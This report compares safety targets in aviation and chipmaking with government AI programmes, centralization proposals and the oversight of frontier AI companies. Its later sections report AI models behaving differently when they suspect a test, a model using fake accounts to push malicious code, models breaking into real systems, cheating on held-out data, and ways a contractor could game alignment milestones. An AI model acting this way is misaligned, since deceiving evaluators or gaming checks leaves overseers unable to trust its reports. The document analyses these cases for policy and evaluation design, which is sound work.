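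The gain over the trend is easier to see here than in aviation, because the trend was upwards. The area of silicon used by the world's chipmakers more than doubled between 1995 and 2010. If the members' output doubled while their emissions fell by 32 per cent, their emissions per unit of output fell by 66 per cent. Some of that fall would have happened without any agreement, since nitrogen trifluoride also cleans faster, which lets a machine process more wafers. The exhaust equipment is better evidence that the agreement mattered, because it costs money and adds nothing a company can sell.

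But the 32 per cent covers only the members' factories. Chip production was shifting to China, Malaysia and Singapore, which were outside the agreement, and the EPA had pointed out that this threatened the goal.

In 2011 the council set a weaker kind of target for 2020, a 30 per cent cut in emissions per square centimetre of silicon, to be met mainly by using the best available methods in new factories. It also asked members to report on the factories they owned in other regions, which closed part of the gap. But the new target didn't limit total emissions, which would rise if output grew by more than 43 per cent, even if every member met the target.

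Progress was slow at first. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *GAMS Outcomes* reports a fall of only 7.1 per cent some years into the decade. The council had first announced a slight rise, because one region had sent in wrong figures. From 2014 American companies also switched to the EPA's compulsory reporting method, which they expected to raise their totals, while everyone else kept the old method. European chipmakers did much better, cutting their total emissions by 42 per cent between 2010 and 2020, according to Electronic Specifier (2021). They announced this while the European Union was reviewing its law on such gases. The review gave them a reason to publicise the cut, and it probably also encouraged them to make it.

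### When a safety target works

People could count the harm from airline crashes and the kilograms of perfluorinated gases emitted. In both cases, they had many past examples to learn from, and engineers already knew fixes that worked. The companies also gained, through fewer crashes or faster cleaning.

The FAA's safety campaign also covered cabin hazards such as loose baggage and passengers without seat belts. These had caused two deaths in ten years, and airlines did not have to report lesser injuries. Without a full count of the harm, the cabin team set no numerical goal and settled for producing educational material for passengers.

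Private flying had far more deaths than the airlines, but much less to gain commercially. It accounted for 98 per cent of fatal accidents in the United States. Private pilots pay for their own equipment, so the teams working on their accidents favoured cheap measures such as training and avoided new rules. They set a goal of 350 fatal accidents for 2007, only four fewer than in 1999. The final count was 313, about 18 per cent below the 1996–98 average, so a small improvement was enough to meet the goal. The airlines cut their accident rate by more than half but missed their harder goal. An agency that wants to report success therefore has a reason to prefer easy goals.

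It also helps if only a few organisations have to act. The Transportation Department aimed for no more than 1 road death per 100 million vehicle-miles by 2008. The rate fell from 1.7 in 1996 to 1.4 in 2007 and then levelled off. Road deaths are easy to count, there are tens of thousands a year, and seat belts and sobriety are known to prevent them. But the country has more than 220 million vehicles, whereas CAST could bring together nearly everyone who had to act.

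A safety target is of little use when there is no known way to meet it. Nobody knew how to make Wilson's all-vegetable chip, so Congress could pay for research but could not sensibly set a deadline. GAO noted in 2000 that the aviation teams had moved fastest on problems that others had already studied. They started late on loss of control, which caused the most deaths on American airliners.

A lack of past cases may be the most dangerous gap, because people can mistake it for safety. GAO warned in the same report that crowded skies around airports could lead to collisions that a study of past accidents would not predict. It dropped its recommendation for more work on future hazards when the FAA said such work was under way. CAST dealt with mid-air collisions late, in a team for "remaining risk".

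On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. *Aviation Safety* gives the FAA's goal for that year as fewer than 4.4 deaths per 100 million people on board. If about a billion people flew, this one accident put the rate above 6. BriefGlance's *Crowded Skies* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route dangerously close to a runway approach. The board had also found that helicopters and airliners had passed close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times since 2021. The FAA's data contained the warnings, as US Airways' flight recorders had for the steep approaches to Charlotte, but this time nobody with the power to move the route acted on them.

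## What governments now do and propose for advanced AI

Few governments have power over advanced AI comparable to the FAA's power over the helicopter route near Reagan National Airport, which it could have moved. Governments pay for research, computers and tests, while private companies mostly decide what to train and when to release it.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, by executive order in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes the goal as doubling scientific productivity within a decade, while the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes it as doubling the country's research output. These goals differ because a country can double its output by doubling its spending,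 without becoming more productive. The July announcements gave no baseline for either goal.

More than 15 agencies have committed the $5 billion, and the projects announced so far account for a small part of it. In July 2026 the Energy Department chose 278 projects from a call for proposals worth $293 million, or about $1 million each if it spends the whole sum on them. The largest will get $60 million over three years for work on nuclear energy. There were more than 5,000 applications, so fewer than 6 per cent succeeded (Stan, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, 2026). In October the department announced twelve more awards, much bigger on average and worth $159 million together, and put the first year's total at 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The Defense Department plans to contribute over $200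 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP).

Universities lead 168 of the July projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The big AI companies are mostly suppliers. PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science* lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among those that signed agreements to take part. Google promised $40 million in AI use and cloud credits, part of more than $800 million that the Department of Energy (2026) says partners have committed.

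Genesis probably does little to speed up frontier AI, because the companies building it are spending hundreds of billions of dollars of their own. It is more likely to speed up the sciences that use AI. It also has some influence on the form AI takes, since agencies are paying for shared datasets, automated laboratories and models trained for particular fields, which companies might not build themselves.

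None of the 18 research challenges that the White House listed in July is about making AI safer. One would use AI to detect biological threats earlier, which fits the idea of developing risk-reducing technologies sooner. Another would speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for nuclear and conventional weapons, and this is safe only if the faster tests are as good as the old ones.

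The Energy Department can drop a selected project for any reason before it signs the award, and Congress can refuse the money each year. The Genesis Mission may also take money from other scientists, though Darío Gil, who runs it, has denied reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it, according to Zhang. But nobody in the mission can stop a company from training a more dangerous model.

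### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells officials to develop a secret test of how good frontier models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence. Because the threshold depends only on hacking ability, a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

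On 29 September Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promises internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". If an auditor finds that the controls don't work, the board decides whether to act.

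Five days later Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice-President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It will coordinate federal efforts to keep the country ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests, and will report to Trump and the White House chief of staff (ABC News, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes a race that the country intends to win. The force therefore has both of the jobs, promotion and protection, that Congress separated when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission, although its announced role is only to coordinate.

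### China's small megaproject and its new plan

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The AI megaproject that followed was modest, at about $300 million spread over dozens of small research projects, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The third round of the Big Fund for chips was more than 150 times larger. In a later funding round for "general-purpose AI", a term that can also mean AGI, a ministry asked for data centres with 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

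These details come from a staged debate between a "believer" and a "sceptic" on whether China was racing to build AGI. ChinaTalk thought the sceptic had the better case, but warned that the debate described early 2025 and that the situation could change quickly.

The government's interest has grown since then. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that the plan calls for national computing hubs, considers "ultra-large" clusters and proposes to "explore" AGI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says the plan is more cautious about data centres. Local governments had built them to meet regional targets whether or not anyone needed them, and the plan gives central officials more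 say over where new ones go.

China's AI policy mostly emphasises using AI. An August 2025 action plan sets targets for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent "penetration" by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati sees these targets as signals to officials and companies, much like those in the Green Book, and thinks output per worker would be a better measure of success. She also cites a report that the government was planning up to 500 billion yuan in new chip subsidies.

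Companies do much of the work, and the plan gives leading ones more freedom to choose their technical approach in state-funded projects. But the Chinese government can stop a product. Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 and had to wait months for a licence to release it to the public. Licences are required only for services offered to the public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without one. For newer industries, the five-year plan favours "trigger-based" regulation. In the DigiChina collection, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang describes this as letting a technology develop and stepping in quickly once concrete risks appear. This approach works only if the first serious accident is small enough to learn from.

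### Europe's gigafactories and Britain's institute

The European Union wants to build computing centres large enough to train frontier models. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €20 billion for about four "gigafactories" with roughly 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and compared the scheme to CERN, the European physics laboratory. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven centres for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. Public money is meant to cover about a third of the cost of the computers, and private partners the rest. As with the Chips Act, the Commission will depend on spending it does not control. The gigafactories mostly steer the speed of AI development, though they might also influence its form if they give European researchers an alternative to American cloud companies.

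Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models, order a company to withdraw one from the European market and impose fines. The office that enforces these rules is part of the Commission department that promotes European AI.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a state programme aimed at the dangers of AI. It grew out of a £100 million taskforce that the government set up in 2023. Its researchers test companies' models for abilities such as hacking or helping to make weapons, and study whether people could lose control of them. The companies take part voluntarily, so the institute can publish a warning but can't block a release.

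In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that pays outside researchers to work on alignment. By February 2026, after OpenAI and Microsoft had joined its backers, the fund had grown to £27 million and had chosen about 60 projects in eight countries. Its budget is less than 1 per cent of what American agencies have committed to Genesis. Some of the money comes from the companies whose models the researchers may study. Those companies would gain from a solution to alignment, but they have less reason to pay for evidence that a product's release should be delayed.

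| Programme | What it mainly steers | Who does the work | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | speed and form of AI for science | universities and national laboratories | Energy Department, Congress |
| American testing order and accord | danger, weakly | AI companies, with government testers and auditors | the companies |
| China's five-year plan | speed of adoption, some form | mostly companies | the state, including before public release |
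| EU gigafactories | speed | private partners with public money | funders; the Commission can also restrict models |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | danger | its own staff and outside researchers | the government can end the tests, but not the companies' work |

### Proposals for a single project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It wanted the government to offer multi-year contracts to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Department to give AI supplies its highest priority rating. The state would have sponsored the programme, but private firms would still have done much of the work.

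The commission's reason was strategic. Commissioner Jacob Helberg argued that countries that exploit a new technology first can shift the balance of power, and that China was racing towards AGI. ChinaTalk's debate, written a few months later, found little evidence that China was racing. If it was not, an open American race to AGI could have given China a reason to start.

Other people want to centralize AI partly for safety. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that start-ups could not protect their models from foreign spies, and that a secure lead over China would give the project time to work on alignment. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse has written about which safety features a centralized project would need.

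*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, goes further and proposes a single international institution, run by its member states, that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. This would end the race if every capable country joined and nobody cheated. The main difficulty is getting countries to join, because those that expect to win the race have the least reason to give it up.

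*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines the narrower idea of merging Western efforts and finds most of the usual arguments inconclusive. If the leading American company were three months ahead of its nearest American rival and nine months ahead of the best Chinese one, stopping for six months to fix a safety problem would let the American rival overtake it. A merged project could stop for six months and still be three months ahead of China. But the merger might also frighten China into spending more or trying harder to steal the model, which would shrink that lead. The effect on security is also uncertain. One project is easier to guard than several but more tempting to attack, and a government could help several companies improve their security without merging them.

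Davidson and Hadshar lean against centralizing AI development in a single project, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they say they are far from confident. They argue that a single project would give whoever controlled it a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. With several projects, companies compete to sell access, and each has some ability to expose or resist another's abuses.

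Peter Barnett, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, are much more worried. Their research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, considers a future in which the United States races to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and uses it to control AI development elsewhere. For this to end well, the project would have to keep its lead, prevent theft of its models, avoid provoking a war and solve alignment quickly, and the government would then have to use its enormous power well. They think failure is likely at several of these steps and could mean human extinction. They would prefer governments to develop ways to shut down dangerous AI work, such as tracking the specialised chips it needs, and then agree on an international halt.

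The two groups disagree more about alignment than about centralization. If engineers can align very capable systems within a few months' lead, who controls those systems matters most, and several rival projects look safer than one. If they can't, several projects are as dangerous as one, which is why Barnett and Scher's group also rejects leaving development to private companies. Both groups' conclusions depend on forecasts that nobody can yet test.

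### A programme for safety research alone

A state could also leave companies to build AI and spend its own money on making it safe. The economist Samuel Hammond argued for this in *We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, a 2023 Politico article. He wanted the government to bring the leading companies together to share their plans in confidence and work jointly on alignment. The companies would have to train and test risky models in secure government data centres, cut off from the internet. Hammond reasoned that competition pushes each company to move faster than it would like, and that only a government can make them all cooperate.

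Hammond's version would therefore go beyond funding research by requiring the companies to take part. Britain's Alignment Project is closer to a pure safety programme, but it is tiny. A larger programme would face the problem that safety researchers often need the most capable models, which belong to companies. Some safety work also speeds up AI. For example, researchers developed training on people's preferences partly to make models follow human intentions, and the technique later helped make chatbots popular.

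### The 2026 proposals to pace development

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They worry that AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, so progress could become too fast for the people who are supposed to check it.

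Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for a slowdown and set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Under his proposed laws, leading companies would have to assess their models' risks and accept outside testers, some of them working inside the companies. The government could block a risky training run. When a company had a much stronger model, it would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

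The effect of such a wait depends on what companies may do in the meantime. If a company releases a much stronger model every six months, stopping all work on the next one for 90 days would lengthen the cycle by half. If people and older models continued the research, the cycle might lengthen by only a few weeks. Anthropic's recent delay gives a rough idea of the effect. In November the company postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, but it continued its smaller-scale research and its rivals made no similar promise. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A law that bound every American company would probably delay them longer, though it would not bind Chinese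 companies.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford assessments and testers more easily than new ones. But the plan would also let officials block Anthropic's own training runs. Congress would probably have to pass a law to give them that power, since the June order provides only for voluntary access, and the September accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time.

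## Which features would carry over to advanced AI

People who design AI policy often borrow from other fields. In September, Dario Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators station in banks. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A borrowed idea is likely to work only if the conditions that made it work before also hold for AI.

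### The dispute over analogies

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, an article for the security website War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are leading AI policy astray. Gibbons finds one comparison useful, in that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But a bomb kills people directly, while a released model causes harm later, when some users misuse it, so rules about who may launch a weapon are little help in deciding who may use a chatbot.

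Vermeer, who compared AI with four earlier technologies for RAND, found that governments control physical things much more easily than ideas or software. The right comparison therefore depends on how AI develops. If dangerous AI needs huge resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor, a system like the one for nuclear technology might suit it. If people can get hold of it easily, genetic engineering is a better guide. Both could be true of the same model, because training a frontier model takes a data centre full of advanced chips, but the finished model is a file that a thief can copy.

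Chessen and Martell (2025, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*) want a state AI programme, but think Apollo is a better model for it than the Manhattan Project. Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4 per cent of American GDP a year, equal to about $100 billion now. The Manhattan Project was a secret military project to develop one kind of weapon. Chessen and Martell fear that a secret AI project would provoke China and lose the public's trust, as they think nuclear power did through its association with the bomb. Openness did help Apollo, since Congress could question NASA in public after the 1967 fire. But Apollo had one goal and one customer, and ended when it reached that goal. Chessen and Martell's programme would cover schooling, health care, electricity supply, data collection and diplomacy with China.

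This is a good case against copying a whole programme, but a weaker one against copying part of it. Pfizer's vaccine contract succeeded because a large trial could show whether the vaccine worked, and because somebody other than Pfizer judged the result. Officials can check whether those two conditions hold for a piece of software. Ignoring precedents is also risky. Vermeer recalls President Kennedy's warning that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Kennedy had almost no experience of controlling such weapons to draw on.

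### Four ways in which AI is different

Private firms hold the AI technology. NASA could stop work by ending a contract, but AI companies earn money from the public and other businesses, so they would carry on without government support.

AI also changes within months. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models plan experiments in AI research, with a fixed coding agent doing the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human expert on each task, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, it would grow about a hundredfold in the 20 months NASA took to classify the Starliner flight as a serious mishap. The quality of the models' final results has doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months, but would still be 2.6 times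 as high after 20 months.

An AI model is easier to copy than a jet engine. A country that steals the plans of a jet engine still has to learn to build it, which has taken China decades, whereas a thief who steals a model can run it straight away on suitable chips.

Nobody has an acceptance test for alignment. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, states that alignment "is not solved" and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will behave as intended.

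These differences affect some features of the earlier programmes much more than others.

| Feature | What it needed before | Does AI meet the condition? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed technical milestones | a result that outsiders can check | for abilities and some known faults | carries over in part |
| Payment on results | a test that is hard to game and an outside judge | for narrow tasks | small contracts only |
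| Several rival performers | rivals that fail for different reasons | many firms, but similar methods | useful for safety research |
| Independent body able to stop work | legal power, data, expertise, political protection | expertise, and some of the data | carries over, but needs a law |
| Protected dissent | a safe route to someone with power | not reliably | carries over, but needs a law |
| Shared incident data | few organisations and many near misses | yes | carries over best |
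| A voice for outsiders | something they can refuse | for data centres, not for models | carries over in part |
| Planned stopping points | a trigger fixed beforehand and a neutral judge | triggers, but the firms judge them | carries over if others judge |

### What testers can measure

China met most of its space targets partly because engineers had clear tasks, such as landing a rover on Mars, where success is easy to judge. Officials can set similar milestones for what an AI system can do, and some alignment faults are measurable too. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) addresses ten of them, including deception, flattering the user, and giving in to "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

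People can disagree about whether a company has reached a milestone even when it is numerical. Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes it as a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI began to help. In August 2026, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's findings, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, so models now score too high for the tests to register further improvement.

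METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then examined a large amount of Anthropic's private data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed the threshold by then. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It was unclear for several months whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and on Jaffe and Sherburn's faster measure, models double their efficiency in three months.

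Measuring alignment as a whole is much harder, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. AISI found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 per cent of cases. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 trials, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 3 in 1,000. But if it suspected a test in 960 of those trials, only the other 40 are good evidence about ordinary use, where the rate could be as high as 3 in 40, or 7.5 per cent.

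During an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. A sponsor paying for better behaviour would need to know which.

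Good behaviour may also fail to carry over from one situation to another. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts. But the evidence is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues cut older Claude models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero by training them to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

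Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons for thinking that the company's models have no severe hidden fault affecting all their behaviour. One is its experience with earlier models. Hilliard Paige warned NASA against this kind of reasoning before the Apollo 1 fire. But Anthropic concedes that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

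An official who can't measure a result can ask experts to judge it, as NASA does when it sets an award fee. For *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton built 92 pairs of AI safety proposals that experienced researchers had scored from 1 to 5, using only judgments in which the researchers reported strong confidence. They estimate that human researchers would pick the higher-scored proposal in a pair 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model picked it 60 per cent of the time, or in about 55 pairs, and coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in 26. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. So human experts still have to make these judgments, and even on the clearest cases they disagree nearly a quarter of the time.

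### A contract for an alignment method

Suppose a government wants a training method that stops AI models from deceiving people. It defines deception as giving a false answer to a question that the model answers correctly in a neutral setting. A small model gives deceptive answers to 30 per cent of the questions on a public test. The government offers a fixed price of $20 million in four payments.

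| Milestone | Payment | How a firm could game it | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut deception to 10 per cent on the public test without lowering general ability | $3m | train on questions like the test's, or teach the model to refuse awkward ones | pay little for this step and count refusals |
| Do the same on a hidden test | $5m | submit many variants until one passes by luck | allow one attempt and use a long test |
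| Show that the method works on a model four times larger | $5m | use training that teaches the model to recognise tests | disguise the tests as ordinary use |
| Show that it will still work on much more capable models | $7m | argue about what counts as proof | none that is reliable |

The technical work for the first three steps is realistic. Chen and colleagues had AI agents invent training methods, each of which took about 30 minutes to apply on one advanced chip. The best methods reduced the faults on a separate test, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger, while largely preserving the models' general ability. They also outperformed methods devised by 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours.

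The firm could easily game the first step by training its model on hundreds of questions that resemble the public ones. The model might then deceive on 5 per cent of the test questions but 28 per cent of others. It could also learn to avoid false answers by refusing every awkward question. A general ability test would miss these refusals if it contained no awkward questions.

A hidden test is much better, as long as the firm can't keep retaking it. If the method really cuts deception only to 14 per cent and the hidden test has 100 questions, the firm has about a 16 per cent chance of passing by luck. If it submits ten slightly different versions, each tested on fresh questions, the chance that at least one passes is about 82 per cent. With 1,000 questions, each version would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

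The government also has to keep the hidden test away from the firm. Jaffe and Sherburn separated the model that planned the experiments from the one that ran and scored them, and added two more models to check the messages between them. Another model then audited every run for cheating, and people checked each case it flagged. A third of the invalid submissions were invalid because the model trained on data reserved for checking progress, which the rules forbade. The auditor found no cheating in the final submissions of the newest models. This is encouraging, but keeping the test secret took a lot of work for only eight tasks.

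At the third step, honest testers could still get the wrong answer. If the method mostly teaches a model to recognise tests, the model might deceive on 2 per cent of questions that look like a test and 30 per cent of the rest. Drawing questions from real conversations would help, but only companies have those in large numbers, and users have a right to privacy. Companies also hold nearly all the largest models, so the firm with the contract would have to be one of those companies or get help from one.

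The fourth step matters most because a government wants protection against future systems. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a LessWrong post (frmsaul, 2026), distinguishes "number-go-up tasks", whose results anyone can check, from problems that are harder to score. Whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models is one of the harder problems. The government could test the technique on the next generation of models, but the firm would have to wait for its money, and the same question would arise for the generation after that. The government could instead ask a panel of experts, but the firm would be reluctant to stake $7 million on a panel that might well disagree.

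A firm could therefore collect $13 million and abandon the contract, leaving the government with a method that lowers scores on three tests. The contract might still be worth signing if the known fault is doing harm now and the government assumes it is buying only the first three steps. It would do better to fund the fourth step the way it funds basic research, through grants or by reimbursing costs.

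### Rival firms and rival methods

NASA paid for two capsules so that one could replace the other. Several AI firms already compete without state help, and outsiders can compare them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR assess the risk from AI agents used inside their companies over the same month. Evaluators who see four companies' practices can tell which precautions are feasible, much as NASA could tell from SpaceX's success how far Boeing had fallen behind.

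Having several competing AI developers protects less against failure than it seems to, because most of them build similar models in similar ways. Six vaccines of the same type might all have failed together, and four chatbots with the same design might too. Chessen and Martell want the government to fund alternative technical approaches because private money is concentrated on one. They aim to keep America from falling behind, but their idea suits safety research better, because every competitor can use a new approach to alignment, whereas a new approach to building AI adds another competitor to the race.

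Rivalry also puts a company at a disadvantage if it is careful alone. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. One is that the third version of the company's safety policy dropped promises to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility, and he defended its strategy of staying at the frontier, where its example can raise the whole industry's standards. Both of his points can be right, since a leader's example has more influence and a leader that stops alone soon loses its position. A government doesn't need to pay more firms to join this race.

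### Who can check the companies

An independent regulator needs expertise and access to data, among other things. METR clearly has the expertise, and its access to data has improved quickly. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could edit the summary.

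In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models was low. The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a protection that will disappear as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

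METR had much more private data in November for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, so readers at least know that they cannot check much of the argument.

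*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR works in a research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and by its own account some of its people have strong social ties to them. Gyges thinks that the independence rules for accountants, if applied to METR, would probably force it to withdraw. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has given METR. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic partly answer the complaint about independence. The complaint about authority is harder to answer, because METR, unlike bank supervisors, does not work for a government that can close the institution it oversees.

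A regulator with the power to stop AI work could start operating before anyone has an acceptance test for alignment. In 2020 the FDA could keep a vaccine off the market until its maker showed that it was safe enough, without having to prove that it was dangerous. An AI regulator could likewise refuse a training run because the company's evidence was poor. Without a clear test, though, its refusals might look arbitrary or political, as the vague American rules on dangerous pathogens did to many biologists. Reviews need not be slow. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine three weeks after the company applied, which is short even by the standards of AI.

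The wording of the law would matter a great deal. Mowshowitz relays Calvin's complaint that a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic would have made it very hard for officials to block a company's system and would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

### Dissent and incident reports

Staff who see a danger need to reach someone who can act on it and doesn't share the managers' interest in going ahead. The NASA staff who objected to bringing astronauts home on Starliner had someone like that, but Thiokol's engineers didn't before the Challenger launch in 1986.

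On 9 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that the company accused them of breaking its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers feared that the company's messages about the affair had discouraged open disagreement, which could be true even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

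A law could let employees take technical concerns to a government office that must keep them confidential, and forbid companies to punish them for it. A right to publish anything would go too far, because companies have secrets that rivals could use. The law would need no acceptance test and would work however fast AI advanced, but the office would need staff who understood the complaints and the power to act on them.

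Sharing incident data would carry over even more easily. Airlines pooled reports of near misses because there were few airlines, each could learn from its safe flights, and the regulator promised not to punish honest mistakes. Similarly, only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they keep transcripts of what their models do.

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some from other tests with internet access. Staff noticed the missing transcripts in August, while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident, dating from January. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine 9.2 million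 of them more closely, and found nothing else as bad. The same outside firm had built the test in all four cases. The firm had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Other customers of that firm would want to know about the mistake at once.

Preparing for an outside review therefore revealed an incident that the company's own search had missed. Another long-standing fault, a gap in Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, went unnoticed for eleven months, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

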